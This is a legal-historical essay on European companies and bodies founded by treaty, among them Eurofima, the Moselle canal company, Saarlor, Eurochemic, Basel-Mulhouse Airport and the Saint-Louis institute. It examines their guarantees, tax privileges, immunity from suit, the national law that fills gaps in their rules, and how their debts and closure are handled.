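If Eurofima ends a contract because a railway is late with its payments, it can demand the equipment back, claim damages and keep the instalments already paid. Suppose a railway buys wagons for 10 million francs in ten yearly instalments, pays six and then defaults. Eurofima can take back the wagons, keep the 6 million francs and sue for its remaining loss. This is harsh on the railway, and its other creditors might not have known that the wagons belonged to someone else. But the arrangement should make Eurofima a safer borrower, and so reduce what all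 the railways pay for their equipment.

According to the 2021 memorandum, Eurofima now either secures title to the equipment or obtains an equivalent security interest, in particular a pledge.

### Who pays when a railway does not

The governments recognised in the preamble that investors would lend to the company only if the railways kept their promises to it in all circumstances. Article 5 therefore requires each government to guarantee what its shareholder railway owes to Eurofima, unless the state is already liable under its own law for all of that railway's debts.

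When they signed, Austria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland declared that their law already made the state liable. The duty has one exception. If a shareholder railway guarantees the payments of a railway that is not a shareholder, no government has to stand behind that guarantee.

The original statutes added a smaller guarantee from the shareholders. Eurofima could call on it only after the contract's other guarantees and a special reserve, built up from profits, had failed to cover the loss. Each shareholder then paid in proportion to its stake, up to the nominal value of its shares. If 10 million francs of the loss remained, the French railway, with 26 per cent of the shares, would pay 2.6 million. It would never pay more than 13 million, the nominal value of its shares.

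The shareholders' guarantee is coming to an end. It does not cover financing contracts made since 1 January 2018, or older contracts to the extent that Eurofima has refinanced them with money borrowed since that date. For payment on a newer contract, Eurofima can turn first to the railway, then to the state that guarantees the railway's debts, and finally to its own reserve. Public transport authorities may now own shares in Eurofima and guarantee the debts of railways in their area, so in some cases a local or regional government can be the guarantor instead of the state.

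All these guarantees are promises to Eurofima, not to the people who lend it money. Eurofima warned investors in 2021 that the shareholders' guarantee covers what railways owe the company and does not cover the company's own bonds. If Italy's railway and the Italian state both failed to pay, a bondholder could not sue the French railway for its share. Only Eurofima could make that claim, and the bondholder would benefit because the company would have more money to pay its debts.

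Until Eurofima has repaid all its borrowing from before 2018, it must use any money it collects under the shareholders' guarantee to pay those older lenders first. Investors who buy newer bonds accept this order in the bonds' terms and must hand over anything they receive in breach of it.

The convention neither makes the governments liable for Eurofima's debts in general nor rules out such liability. The question may have seemed unimportant in practice because, with the states' guarantees, the company would fail only if several states defaulted or if it suffered losses unrelated to the railways.

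### Tax neutrality and the six Swiss concessions

Buying a wagon through Eurofima could expose a railway to extra tax and customs duty, because Eurofima buys the wagon from the manufacturer and then sells it to the railway. The state may tax two sales instead of one, and the wagon may cross a border more often. Article 7 requires each government to ensure, where necessary, that a railway bears no more tax or customs duty than if it had bought the same equipment directly.

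The rule is meant to be tax-neutral, so a railway that would have paid a purchase tax on its own wagons may still owe it when it acquires them through Eurofima. The signatories also agreed that a country does not have to pass an exemption if its law already produces this result, and Germany declared that its law did.

Switzerland went further because the company's profits, shares and bonds would otherwise have fallen under its tax laws. In an Additional Protocol it granted six concessions, which last as long as Eurofima has its seat in Switzerland:

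1. no stamp duty (a tax on issuing securities) on the company's shares
2. no national defence tax, the federal direct tax of the time, on its income, capital and reserves, and no later federal direct tax that replaces it
3. no stamp duties or withholding tax on bonds and their interest, if the company offers the bonds only abroad, does not list them on a Swiss stock exchange and makes all payments on them through offices abroad
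4. no withholding tax on dividends that the company pays to railways
5. no surcharge on the fee for entry in the commercial register
6. no cantonal or communal tax on its income and wealth in Basel-Stadt

Unlike the Bank for International Settlements, Eurofima has no general exemption from direct taxes, only the listed concessions. It apparently has to pay the basic registration fee, because the protocol removes only the surcharge. Without the words about later taxes in the second concession, Switzerland could have avoided it by replacing the national defence tax with another under a new name.

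The conditions on bonds still seem to shape how Eurofima borrows. The 2021 programme allowed it to have up to 20 billion euros of debt outstanding, but barred anyone from offering the bonds for subscription in Switzerland and ruled out listing them on Swiss stock exchanges. Tax is probably the reason, since these restrictions closely match the wording of the protocol. The terms also let Eurofima repay the bonds early if a future Swiss tax on the interest obliged it to pay bondholders extra to make up for the deduction.

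Money transfers were another concern in 1955, when many countries still restricted them. Article 9 obliges each government to allow the payments the company needs, within that government's currency rules. Switzerland attached an interpretation under which the proceeds of a loan raised in another country would reach Eurofima only as far as the company needed them to meet its obligations. The Netherlands declared that it was not bound by this interpretation.

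### Who can sue Eurofima

Under Article 14, disputes between governments about the convention go to the International Court of Justice, unless they agree on another procedure. Neither Eurofima nor anyone who deals with it can use this route. Article 3 gives the Swiss courts jurisdiction over disputes between the company and a railway if Swiss law governs the contract. The convention has no rule about claims by anyone else, such as a supplier or an employee.

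According to a report in the legal literature, Eurofima is immune from suit in Switzerland. The report relies on the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's 1966 judgment in *Italian Republic v. Beta Holding*, which Caflisch discussed in a 1975 survey of Swiss practice. On this account, the court accepted that Eurofima had legal personality in Swiss law because it was a person in international law, and granted it immunity.

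The full name of the case casts doubt on this. Italy, its transport ministry and its state railways were on one side, and a company called Beta Holding and the Basel authority that freezes debtors' assets were on the other. Eurofima was not a party. The most likely explanation is that a creditor of Italy tried to seize Italian assets in Basel, perhaps including the Italian railways' stake in Eurofima. If so, the immunity at issue would have been Italy's.

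The same account also wrongly places Switzerland outside the treaty that created Eurofima. The Swiss government's copy, *Convention relative à la constitution d'«Eurofima»*, lists Switzerland as a party and has a place for its signature, and the convention could not enter into force until Switzerland had ratified it. The reported reasoning depends on this mistake. A court might well ask whether a company is an international person if its own country has no treaty about it. But Switzerland had a treaty that made its own company law applicable, so the court did not need to rely on international personality.

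The founding texts do not support immunity either. None of the convention's seventeen articles grants it. The Additional Protocol deals only with tax, and the protocol of signature records interpretations and declarations on matters such as guarantees, taxes and currency transfers. Article 3 mentions the Swiss courts because Eurofima needed a court in which to recover its wagons, and several of the railways belonged to foreign states, which might have objected to being sued in Switzerland. The mention does not imply that the company would otherwise be immune.

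Immunity also arose in a later Swiss case, *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992). Building contractors asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul an arbitration award in their dispute with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. One question was whether, and to what extent, CERN was immune under its 1955 headquarters agreement with Switzerland. Eurofima's founding texts contain no comparable provision on immunity.

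When Switzerland grants an organisation immunity, it insists that the organisation provide another way to settle disputes under private law, according to a Council of Europe document on Swiss practice. Eurofima's convention has no such clause, which suggests that the governments did not mean to keep suppliers and employees out of court. The convention dates from 1955, when Swiss practice may have been less strict, but CERN's agreement from the same year did require CERN to provide for the settlement of disputes.

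In its 2021 bond documents, the company described itself as a "public international body", a status that exempts its bonds from the usual prospectus rules in the European Union and Britain. Neither the summary of the programme nor the description of the company mentions immunity, though an investor would want to know about it. The omission is only weak evidence that the company lacks immunity, because borrowers that have it often waive it in the detailed terms of their bonds. English law governs most of the bonds, so their holders do not depend on Swiss law to interpret their contracts.

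Schröer's view that Eurofima is a national company modified by treaty fits the texts better than the reported immunity does. A furniture supplier with an unpaid bill could not sue the Bank in a Swiss court, but it could probably sue Eurofima in Basel, as it could any other customer.

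## The Moselle canal company and Saarlor: two companies from the 1956 Franco-German settlement

In Luxembourg on 27 October 1956, a year after the Eurofima convention, the French and German foreign ministers signed a treaty on the Saar, a coal-mining region on the border between their countries. CVCE's *Traité sur le règlement de la question sarroise* (1956) explains that the treaty set the terms for the region's return to West Germany. On the same day, the two countries and Luxembourg agreed to open the Moselle to large ships. The Bundestag's *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für auswärtige Angelegenheiten*, a report by the German parliament's foreign affairs committee, covers both treaties and a third on the upper Rhine.

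The Saar and Moselle treaties each created a company. The International Company of the Moselle was a German company modified by treaty, much as Eurofima is a Swiss one. Saarlor, which sold coal, had one seat in Germany and another in France, and its founders chose both countries' laws to apply where its own rules did not cover a matter.

### A German company for a river in three countries

The Moselle flows from France along the border between Luxembourg and Germany, and joins the Rhine at Koblenz. The three governments wanted ships of 1,500 tonnes to reach Thionville, in the steel region of Lorraine. The United Nations' *Convention on the canalization of the Moselle* (1956), the published text of the treaty, includes plans for thirteen dams with locks and a channel at least 40 metres wide.

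Lorraine's industry had a lot to gain from the canal, but of the 540 kilometres of affected riverbank, 448 were in Germany, 55 in France and 37 in Luxembourg. France was therefore going to pay for works that German authorities would mostly carry out on German soil, and a joint company gave it a say in how they spent the money.

The governments chose a GmbH, the German form of limited-liability company, with its seat in Trier. The treaty does not explain the choice, but most of the works were in Germany, and a GmbH suits a company with a few owners who do not intend to sell their shares. The company did not legally exist until it was entered in the German commercial register. According to the Moselle Commission, the owners founded it in 1957 and construction began the following year.

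The governments estimated the cost at 370 million Deutschmarks and divided it as follows.

| Million DM | Share capital | Non-repayable contribution | Loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 50 | 70 | 0 | 120 |
| France | 50 | 10 | 188 | 248 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 102 | 80 | 188 | 370 |

The non-repayable contributions were for purposes other than navigation. If the works cost more than planned, Germany and France would share the excess in the ratio 120 to 250.

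France provided two thirds of the Moselle company's money but had no more control than Germany. The company had two managers, one German and one French, who had to agree on every decision. If they could not, either could take the matter to a supervisory council of six German, six French and two Luxembourg members, which decided by a two-thirds majority. With all fourteen present, a decision needed ten votes, so Luxembourg could not help France or Germany outvote the other. Decisions of the general meeting normally needed two thirds of the capital, which had the same effect. Luxembourg held only 2 per cent of the shares, but decisions that directly affected its territory required its agreement.

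### How far German law applied

Article 9 subjected the company first to the treaty, then to its statutes, and then to German law on the GmbH. Schröer thought that German law would have applied even without this clause, because the company belonged to the German legal system from the start. Drück, whose book Schröer cited, believed that national law applies only because of such clauses.

The founders used the statutes to exclude some German rules that could have threatened the project. German law allowed a court or public authority to dissolve a GmbH in certain circumstances, but the statutes ruled this out. They also ruled out the withdrawal or expulsion of an owner, even for serious reasons. However, where German law required a higher majority for a vote than the statutes did, German law applied.

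Germany remained free to change its company law. If a change harmed the owners' rights, the German government had to take all necessary steps to protect those rights. This promise did not cover the company's creditors.

Changing the statutes required a unanimous vote at the general meeting, so Luxembourg had a veto. Because the states were the shareholders, they did not need a separate government review like Eurofima's. But some of the most important rules, including the amount of capital and the nationality of the managers, were also in the treaty, so a vote to amend the statutes would not have changed them.

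The treaty gave the company no immunity from suit or execution, so a supplier could presumably sue it in a German court, as it could any other GmbH. Disputes between the three governments went to arbitration. During construction, the governments could agree to a faster procedure before a single expert from another country.

### What the company did and what the states kept

The canal company raised the money and supervised the spending, while each state's navigation service managed the works on its own stretch of the river. The governments did not create the single cross-border operator that Motz had thought the canal needed.

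The German navigation service drew up the plans for a lock at Müden, in Germany, and the company had to approve them. If a landowner refused to sell, Germany could expropriate the land. The company paid for the land, but Germany owned it. The service then invited bids and signed the contract with the builder, with the company's approval. The company checked the bills and either paid them or gave the service the money to pay them. If the builder went to court, the service handled the case, and the company took part only when the case raised a fundamental question or involved a lot of money.

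The works needed permits under the law of the country where they took place. The governments promised that their authorities would apply national rules in the way that made the works easiest, but did not exempt the company from those rules. Unusually, its staff could choose between the social security system of their workplace and that of their home country.

Once the canal opened, each state operated, maintained and renewed its own section. Each kept the exclusive right to generate electricity from the river on its territory. The company had no authority over ships. The Rhine's police and safety rules applied, and the Moselle Commission could adapt them for the Moselle by unanimous vote. The Commission is a separate intergovernmental body in Trier, as the Moselle Commission's *Who we are* explains, and first met in December 1962. National navigation courts dealt with offences on the river,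 damage caused by ships and disputes over tolls.

### Tax treatment

Under Article 46, the project could not be taxed more than it would have been if the states' own authorities had carried out the works. Eurofima's treaty sets a similar limit for railways.

The company paid no tax on its profits, its formation or the issue of its shares, and no turnover tax on its dealings with the three administrations under the treaty. These exemptions applied only while it kept to its purpose. They did not cover charges for services or property for its employees' personal use, and Germany reserved the right to tax the company's purchases of real estate. Equipment for the works could enter each country temporarily free of customs duty, but the owner might owe the duty later if it sold the equipment or used it for something else.

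### Tolls that never repaid the loans

Ships paid tolls to the states, which passed the money on to the company. It had to use the tolls in a fixed order:

1. the cost of collecting the tolls
2. its own running costs
3. lock and dam staff
4. maintenance and renewal, at a flat 1.9 million marks a year in 1955 prices
5. interest on the loans at 5 per cent
6. loan repayments, with interest and repayment together coming to 5.5 per cent of the original loans each year
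7. a return of 3 per cent on the share capital
8. faster repayment of the loans, and finally repayment of the share capital

On the planned figures, items 4 to 7 alone required about 15.3 million marks a year: 1.9 million for maintenance, 10.3 million for the French loans and 3.1 million for the shareholders. If the tolls brought in less, the payments to lenders and shareholders were postponed, and no state had to make up the difference. France, as the only planned lender, therefore bore the main risk.

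The company could not raise tolls to cover a shortfall. The treaty tied them to the tolls on the Main and the Neckar, two comparable German rivers, and only the three governments together could set different rates.

The heads of state opened the waterway on 26 May 1964, according to the Bundestag's *Abschlußbericht über die Arbeiten zur Schiffbarmachung der Mosel*. Lorraine's coal and steel industry was already beginning to decline, and the Saar's followed. The German federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vierten Protokoll vom 18. September 2023* (2025), a bill to approve changes to the treaty, gives this decline as the main reason for the company's losses. The company never earned enough to make the planned loan repayments.

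By then it owed Germany about 81 million euros in loans and 212 million in interest, and France about 263 million plus interest. In marks, the loans were about 158 million from Germany and 514 million from France. The 1956 plan included no German loan and only 188 million marks from France. The two countries' loans beyond that plan are almost exactly in the ratio the treaty set for cost overruns, which suggests that the works cost more than twice the estimate.

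The company's debts far exceeded its assets, which were worth only a few thousand euros because the states owned the land and ran the locks. An ordinary GmbH in this position would risk insolvency proceedings, but the Moselle company could continue because its large creditors were its owners and the treaty postponed its debts to them.

### The end of the Moselle company

Germany abolished tolls on its other inland waterways at the start of 2019, so the Moselle tolls no longer had the rates they were supposed to follow. Germany and Luxembourg wanted to abolish the Moselle tolls too. France still believed that users should pay for waterways, and agreed only in return for compensation. Germany and Luxembourg promised the French waterways agency the tolls they received for January 2023 to June 2025, minus certain costs. Germany expected to pay about 9.5 million euros.

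In September 2023 the three states signed a protocol that removed the company and the common tolls from the treaty. They also agreed to give up their loans, the interest and their share capital. For Germany this meant writing off about 317 million euros. Any state that failed to take a step required for dissolving the company would have to compensate the others.

The German parliament passed the law approving the protocol in June 2025, and the upper house let it through in July, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu dem Vierten Protokoll vom 18. September 2023* (2025) records. On 19 November the three governments exchanged ratifications in Berlin, according to Chronicle.lu's *Historic Step for Luxembourg's Inland Navigation as Moselle Charges Abolished* (2025). The protocol took effect that day and ended the tolls.

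The company's last task was to distribute the tolls, and all it has left to do now is wind itself up. The owners planned to vote for its dissolution by the end of 2025. German company law then requires a one-year waiting period, and the German government expected the whole process to take about 15 months. On that timetable, the company would be removed from the commercial register in early 2027.

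The Moselle still carries freight, and the Moselle Commission continues its work. Rhein-Zeitung's *Aus für Ausbau der Moselschleusen ist besiegelt* (2026) put freight at about seven million tonnes. The planners of 1956 had designed the lock approaches for about ten million tonnes a year and reserved space for a second lock at each of the thirteen dams. Germany had been building second locks since 2003 from its own budget, outside the company, but the newspaper reported in November 2026 that the expansion was over.

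### Saarlor: two seats and two laws

The Saar treaty's chapter on coal had sections on the Warndt mining area, coal sales and the organisation of the Saar's mines (German text, CVCE 2013). Under the articles on sales, France and Germany created Saarlor, whose German name means Saar-Lorraine Coal Union. It had seats in Saarbrücken and Strasbourg.

Other treaty companies fall back on the law of one host state. Under Article 84 of the Saar treaty, both German and French law applied to Saarlor where the treaty had no rule. Schröer found this unusual and thought the company's two seats were probably the reason.

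The clause works unless a question concerns the whole company and the two laws differ on it. Suppose the general meeting took a decision after shareholders had received too little notice, and neither the treaty nor the statutes covered the consequences. If German law made the decision void and French law let it stand, Saarlor could not comply with both.

A court could try to apply only the rules common to both laws, but there would be none on the disputed point. It could apply the law of the office where the meeting took place, but then the company could choose its law by choosing where to meet. If each country's courts applied their own law, the same decision could be valid in Strasbourg and void in Saarbrücken. The founders could have avoided most of these problems by choosing one law for the company's internal affairs and leaving each office under local law for everything else. Coal sales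 posed less of a problem, since the parties to a contract can usually choose which law governs it.

### Did Saarlor outlive its treaty?

The treaty established Saarlor for 25 years. The term ended in 1981, but the company carried on without an amendment to the treaty.

Rolshoven and Jehne had defended this solution in a 1979 essay, arguing that Saarlor's statutes allowed its own organs to extend the company's life if both governments approved. Both governments had an interest in the company and neither objected, so it is hard to see whose rights under the treaty the extension could have infringed.

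Seidl-Hohenveldern replied that the decision may have been ultra vires (beyond the powers of those who took it). He accepted in general that states acting together could depart from a company's charter, but he thought the terms of this treaty might set a limit. He would have preferred the two states to amend the treaty.

His objection seems stronger. The company's organs owed their powers to the treaty, which gave the company 25 years. Eurofima's shareholders could extend their company's life because the convention set no fixed term. Governments can also agree to an extension without asking their parliaments, but the German parliament had voted on a treaty with a fixed term. Amending the treaty would have removed the doubt, as an amendment did when the Moselle company's owners decided to close it.

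Because of this doubt, a customer who owed Saarlor money in 1982 might have argued that the company no longer existed. A court would then have had to decide whether German or French law applied, and what happens under that law to a company whose term has run out.

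## Eurochemic: a Belgian company that governments would not let close

On 20 December 1957, twelve European governments signed a convention in Paris to found Eurochemic, a nuclear fuel reprocessing company with its seat at Mol in Belgium. Reprocessing chemically treats used reactor fuel to recover plutonium and unused uranium, and leaves highly radioactive waste. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*, the company was the first joint undertaking of the European Nuclear Energy Agency, which belonged to the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). Spain joined in 1959, according to a brochure on the history of Eurochemic.

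### A Belgian share company

As at Eurofima, the law of the host state applied only where the convention and the statutes had no rule. The Austrian parliament's copy, the Nationalrat's *Übereinkommen über die Gründung der Europäischen Gesellschaft für die chemische Aufarbeitung bestrahlter* (1959), contains both texts. Neither has a rule on whether the shareholders must pay the company's debts, so Belgian company law governed that question.

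Eurochemic's capital was 20 million dollars, divided into 400 shares. The German government and the French atomic energy commission took 17 per cent each, and Belgium and the Italian nuclear research committee 11 per cent each. Sweden took 8 per cent, the Netherlands and Switzerland 7.5 each, Denmark 5.5, Austria and Norway 5 each, Turkey 4 and Portugal 1.5. Most shareholders were governments, but France, Italy, Portugal and Sweden held their shares through their nuclear bodies.

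The owners paid in a fifth of the capital at the start, and the general assembly could call for the rest. The Austrian government told its parliament how the company would spend the capital: 12 million dollars on the plant, 7 million on the first three years of operation after deducting receipts, and 1 million as a reserve. The money was to last until early 1965. The estimate had no separate item for dismantling the plant or storing its waste after it closed.

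Private firms could own shares too, if they came under the jurisdiction of a participating government. A shareholder could sell to a buyer of its own nationality with its government's approval, but most sales to a buyer of another nationality needed the governments' unanimous approval. Belgium reserved the right to pass its shares to Belgian public or private bodies.

The board had fifteen directors with one vote each. Germany, France, Belgium and Italy appointed two each, and Turkey and Portugal shared one. Those four countries therefore had eight votes, enough for an ordinary decision. Loans, reprocessing contracts and new plants required two thirds of the votes.

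### What the governments had to approve

The governments also supervised the company from outside, through a committee that the convention called the Special Group. Each participating government had one representative, so Portugal had as much weight there as Germany. The majority needed for a decision depended on the subject.

| Majority in the Special Group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Proposals for solving problems that a country's laws caused the company |
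| Three quarters | Complaints by directors or shareholders about fuel processing, research spending or access to research results |
| Three quarters | Capital changes that altered the owners' relative stakes |
| Three quarters | Amendments to the statutes on any subject not listed below |
| Unanimity | Amendments on the seat, purpose, admission of shareholders, voting rules, board, patents or interim period |
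| Unanimity | Extending the company's life beyond fifteen years |
| Unanimity | Processing fuel from other countries, or supplying them with fissile material |
| Unanimity | Building another plant or a large extension |

The Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution* (1958), the Belgian bill to approve the convention, explains the arrangement. A share company could draw on the money and energy of private firms, but the Belgian government considered state control indispensable because Eurochemic would handle plutonium.

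These controls went further than Eurofima's, where governments have no say over many amendments. At Eurochemic, every amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the capital in the general assembly and then the governments' approval. Belgium could veto decisions that required unanimity in the Special Group, but it had no additional veto as host.

### Privileges with an end date

Eurochemic paid no direct taxes in Belgium on its property, assets or income. It was also exempt from taxes on its formation, capital increases, liquidation and real estate purchases, and from any levy aimed at it alone. It could import equipment and raw materials free of duty, and nuclear fuel could cross the participating countries' borders without duties or restrictions. It still paid public utility charges.

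Most of the tax and customs privileges were granted for only five years. Any extension required the Special Group to agree unanimously and set a new term, so Belgium could end the tax exemption by refusing to renew it. Switzerland's tax concessions to Eurofima, by contrast, last as long as the company stays in Switzerland. The Belgian government justified the limit to parliament by arguing that a new, experimental industry deserved help, but that permanent privileges would harm competitors that lacked them.

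The protection of the company's property had no such time limit. No authority could requisition, expropriate or confiscate its assets. Creditors could seize assets with a court order, but not the plant or the materials the company needed for its work.

Nothing in the convention gave Eurochemic immunity from suit. The English text mentions only its power to "institute legal proceedings", but the French and German texts give it the capacity to take part in court proceedings generally, including as a defendant. The rule on court-ordered seizure also implies that someone could win a judgment against it. A furniture supplier with an unpaid bill could presumably sue in Belgium and have one of Eurochemic's bank accounts seized.

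### Safety rules and accidents

Eurochemic had to follow Belgian safety law because the convention did not exempt it. The installations were inviolable, but officials could enter them to enforce court judgments and rules on public health and accidents. If Belgian rules caused the company difficulties, the other governments could propose a solution in the Special Group but could not impose one. Belgian and Dutch health officials were already consulting each other about the plant in 1958.

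A second set of inspectors checked that no one used the plant's materials for military purposes. They worked under a separate OEEC treaty, which allowed the nuclear agency to stop deliveries or demand materials back, subject to appeal to a tribunal of seven judges. Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, pointed out that the treaty gave an international agency powers of investigation on Belgian soil. It urged the government to have parliament approve the treaty before the Eurochemic convention, or at least at the same time.

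Neither the convention nor the statutes had a rule on compensation for a nuclear accident, so Belgian law applied. If a leak had contaminated a farm near Mol, the farmer could have sued the company for damages, but could not have seized the plant to collect them.

According to the brochure on Eurochemic, Prince Albert laid the plant's first stone on 7 July 1960. On 29 July, the OEEC Council adopted the Paris Convention on nuclear third-party liability, which Nuclear News (2008) describes as the first international instrument with clear rules on who is responsible for nuclear damage and how much compensation is due. The convention was a general treaty and could govern a claim against Eurochemic only once it was in force for Belgium.

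### What international personality added

Schröer gave Eurochemic as one of two examples of a national company that also had personality in international law through its treaty rights and powers. He emphasised that it remained one legal person. The convention widened the field in which the Belgian company could act but did not create a second, international Eurochemic. The other governments had recognised the company by concluding the convention, so it did not need separate recognition in Germany or Norway.

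The convention obliged all the governments to let the company's fuel cross their borders, permit its currency dealings and let it recruit their nationals. An ordinary Belgian company could not demand any of this from Denmark. On Schröer's view, if Denmark had held up a shipment of spent fuel, Eurochemic could have argued that Denmark had broken a duty owed to the company as well as to the other governments.

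To enforce that right, the company would in practice have needed a government to take up its case. Only governments could bring disputes about the convention to the Special Group, and from there to the tribunal if the governments concerned agreed. Directors and shareholders could complain to the Special Group, but only about fuel processing and research.

Schröer's reasoning also does not make clear why Eurochemic belonged in a different class from Eurofima, whose convention obliges governments to permit payments and prevent extra taxes. How Eurochemic was classified made little difference to creditors, because there was no separate international body they could turn to when the Belgian company ran out of money.

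### Why the company stayed open

Eurochemic trained many of Europe's specialists in nuclear chemistry, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency judged that it failed to promote a joint industrial policy for reprocessing. It also ran into serious financial trouble. Seidl-Hohenveldern, relying on an account by von Busekist, reported that the managers saw no alternative to winding the company up, but the governments ordered it to continue for political reasons. After long negotiations, the governments paid in more than their share of its capital to save it from bankruptcy. He gave no dates or amounts.

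He did not explain the political reasons either. In 1958 the Belgian government had presented the plant as proof that the six states of the new European communities would keep cooperating with the rest of western Europe. Closing the company would have weakened that claim, which may have been one of the political reasons.

Eurochemic's managers could not close the company themselves, because only the general assembly could dissolve it, by a vote of two thirds of the capital. Under the original distribution, this meant 267 of the 400 shares, so Germany and the French commission, which together held 136, could block a dissolution.

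The governments' power to order the company to continue is less clear. The convention gave the Special Group no vote on dissolution and no general power to direct the company's business. The group could make binding rulings only on complaints about fuel processing and research. As shareholders, the governments and their nuclear bodies could refuse to vote for dissolution. If they instead told the board to keep operating at a loss, they exceeded the powers the convention gave the Special Group. Seidl-Hohenveldern did not specify which they did.

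The difference matters to creditors because national courts sometimes hold an owner liable for forcing the directors to run up debts that the company cannot pay. Such an owner is acting more like a manager than like a shareholder using its ordinary right to vote against closing the company. Seidl-Hohenveldern thought that states should be liable in the same exceptional circumstances, and that the order to continue had made the governments directly responsible.

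### Did the governments have to pay?

Germany had the limited liability of an ordinary shareholder, so it risked only the 3.4 million dollars it had subscribed, including the part it had not yet paid in. The extra money went beyond that limit, and Seidl-Hohenveldern inferred that the governments believed they had more than a moral responsibility for the debts.

The payments alone are weak evidence for this. Seidl-Hohenveldern himself described private owners who had paid under public pressure. The insurer Gerling settled the debts of Herstatt Bank in Germany, and the American company Raytheon paid those of its Belgian subsidiary Badger. Neither case shows that shareholders in general must pay a company's debts. The governments also had practical reasons to avoid a bankruptcy, which could have left a radioactive plant without an operator.

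The long negotiations are consistent with governments either accepting or rejecting a legal duty to pay. Even if they accepted it, they might have argued for a long time about how to divide the bill, though they would have had more to argue about if they had not.

The governments' order to keep the company open is a better reason for holding them responsible than the payments they made later. A supplier who extended credit after the managers had wanted to close risked a loss because the governments had kept the company open. A supplier whose bill predated the order would have a weaker claim on this ground.

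### Who keeps the waste

If a company fails, a bank can write off its loan, but someone still has to guard the radioactive waste. In practice this falls to the state where the waste is, whatever company law provides. Belgium owned 11 per cent of Eurochemic's shares, but the plant and its waste were on Belgian territory.

Suppose looking after the waste costs 100 million dollars more than the company has left. Belgium would have to pay the whole 100 million if the owners could rely on limited liability, but only 11 million if they shared the cost in proportion to their capital, with the others paying the remaining 89 million. Limited liability would therefore protect the other owners mainly at the host state's expense. Keeping the plant running could also make the problem worse, because further reprocessing produced more waste.

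Article 32 of the statutes required an agreement with Belgium when the company went into liquidation. The agreement had to cover the storage and control of radioactive waste and whether Belgium would take over all or part of the plant. The article did not divide the costs, set a deadline or set out what would happen if the talks failed. Belgium eventually took over the site and the waste by agreement.

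Article 32 gave Belgium some bargaining power, because the other owners needed its agreement to close the company in the way the statutes required. The convention also remained in force until the winding-up was complete, but Belgium could not leave it while the company had its seat or plant in the country. Any other government could leave after fifteen years, once neither it nor its nationals held shares. The convention made selling those shares easier by preventing the other owners from blocking a sale to another participating government, though few buyers would have wanted shares in a company facing such costs.

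Under the convention, a government that left Eurochemic no longer had to pay for waste from fuel the company had processed while that government was an owner. Eurofima's founders had been more careful, since a government's guarantee there continues after the government withdraws.

The statutes also did not require Eurochemic to set aside money for its closure. It had to put 5 per cent of its profits into a reserve until the reserve reached a fifth of the paid-up capital, which was at most 4 million dollars on the original capital. The reserve could cover losses, but it would stay empty if the company made no profits.

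The best time to divide the cost of the waste was before the first fuel arrived, when Belgium could still refuse to host the plant. But several other countries had offered sites, and the Belgian government wanted the plant to benefit its chemical, metal and electrical industries, so it had little reason to make difficult demands.

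## Basel-Mulhouse Airport and the Saint-Louis institute: international bodies that borrow French law

Eurochemic belonged to the legal system of its host state, but Schröer classed Basel-Mulhouse Airport and the Franco-German Research Institute at Saint-Louis as persons of international law. Both are in France, a few kilometres from Basel, though neither is a French company. Their treaties still apply French law to matters the treaties leave open.

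Basel-Mulhouse Airport belongs to no national legal system, so French law could not fill gaps in its rules unless the treaty provided for it. A subsidiary-law clause therefore matters more to such a body than to a national company such as Eurofima, where Schröer thought the host state's law would apply even without one.

### Two treaties, one model

Basel's old aerodrome was already too small in the 1930s. After the war, France provided land for a new airport and Switzerland paid for the first installations, according to Fuchs's 2017 report to the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*. The airport opened in May 1946, three years before the two countries signed the convention that governs it.

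The convention of 4 July 1949 created a Franco-Swiss "public establishment", a public-law body with its own legal personality. Its board has eight French and eight Swiss members, plus two Germans who only advise (Capo-Canellas, 2017, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances*, a report to the French Senate). Two thirds of the board can propose a change to the statutes, which takes effect once both governments agree.

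The airport has a French and a Swiss customs sector. Swiss officials check people and goods in the Swiss sector, and Switzerland can grant airlines the right to fly from the airport as if it were in Switzerland. In 2016 about 90 per cent of passengers flew under these rights. French authorities control air traffic.

Two articles of the convention deal with French law. Article 1 contains the subsidiary-law clause, which concerns the airport as an organisation. Article 6 concerns the site and everyone on it, and makes French law the only law in force there except where the convention or its annexes expressly provide otherwise. The later tax disputes were about Article 6.

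France and West Germany signed the convention on the Saint-Louis institute on 31 March 1958. The institute carries out weapons research for both countries and has a joint board and two directors. Its founders modelled it on the airport in several respects and apparently also copied the airport's subsidiary-law clause. Schröer, who worked there, found the clause out of place at a research body.

### French rules without French authority

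According to Schröer, a subsidiary-law clause in an international body's treaty copies French rules into that treaty. The airport follows the copied rules because France and Switzerland chose them. They could have chosen Roman law, or the law of a country unconnected to the airport, and the clause would have worked the same way.

The clause therefore gives French authorities no power over either body. It did not expand the jurisdiction of French courts over the institute. The institute brought its staff into the French social security system through its own staff regulations, not through the clause.

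Schröer also concluded that the treaty imports French law as it stood on the date of import. If France rewrote its law of sale in 1970, the airport would still buy runway lights under the rules of 1949. Lawyers more often read a reference to another country's law as including later changes. Schröer rejected that reading because it would let the French parliament alter the airport's rules without asking Switzerland, undermining the airport's independence and the equality of the two states.

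This concern is real, but importing French law as it stood on a fixed date is an awkward solution. The institute's clause refers to "local law" without mentioning a date. A supplier would also have to know rules that France might have repealed decades earlier. Fixing the date is hardly needed, because Schröer had other ways to keep out a French rule that would harm the body.

He applied borrowed French law only under three conditions. First, the treaty or statutes must not already deal with the subject as a whole. If they do, their treatment is complete, even if French law goes into more detail. Second, there must be an existing situation that needs a rule, so French law could not, for instance, require the airport to hold a type of meeting that its own texts do not mention. Third, the French rule must suit the body's purpose and legal nature. A new French rule that obstructed the airport's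 work would fail this condition even if the clause covered later changes to French law.

These limits mainly affect the body's internal affairs. Schröer thought French law applied without restriction to contracts with outsiders, so a furniture supplier with an unpaid bill could rely on the French law of sale.

France's tax, customs, fire and building rules apply to the airport because it is on French territory, not because of the subsidiary-law clause. The airport therefore cannot escape a fire regulation by arguing that the regulation obstructs the airport's purpose. It needs an exemption, which the states can agree by treaty or France can grant on its own.

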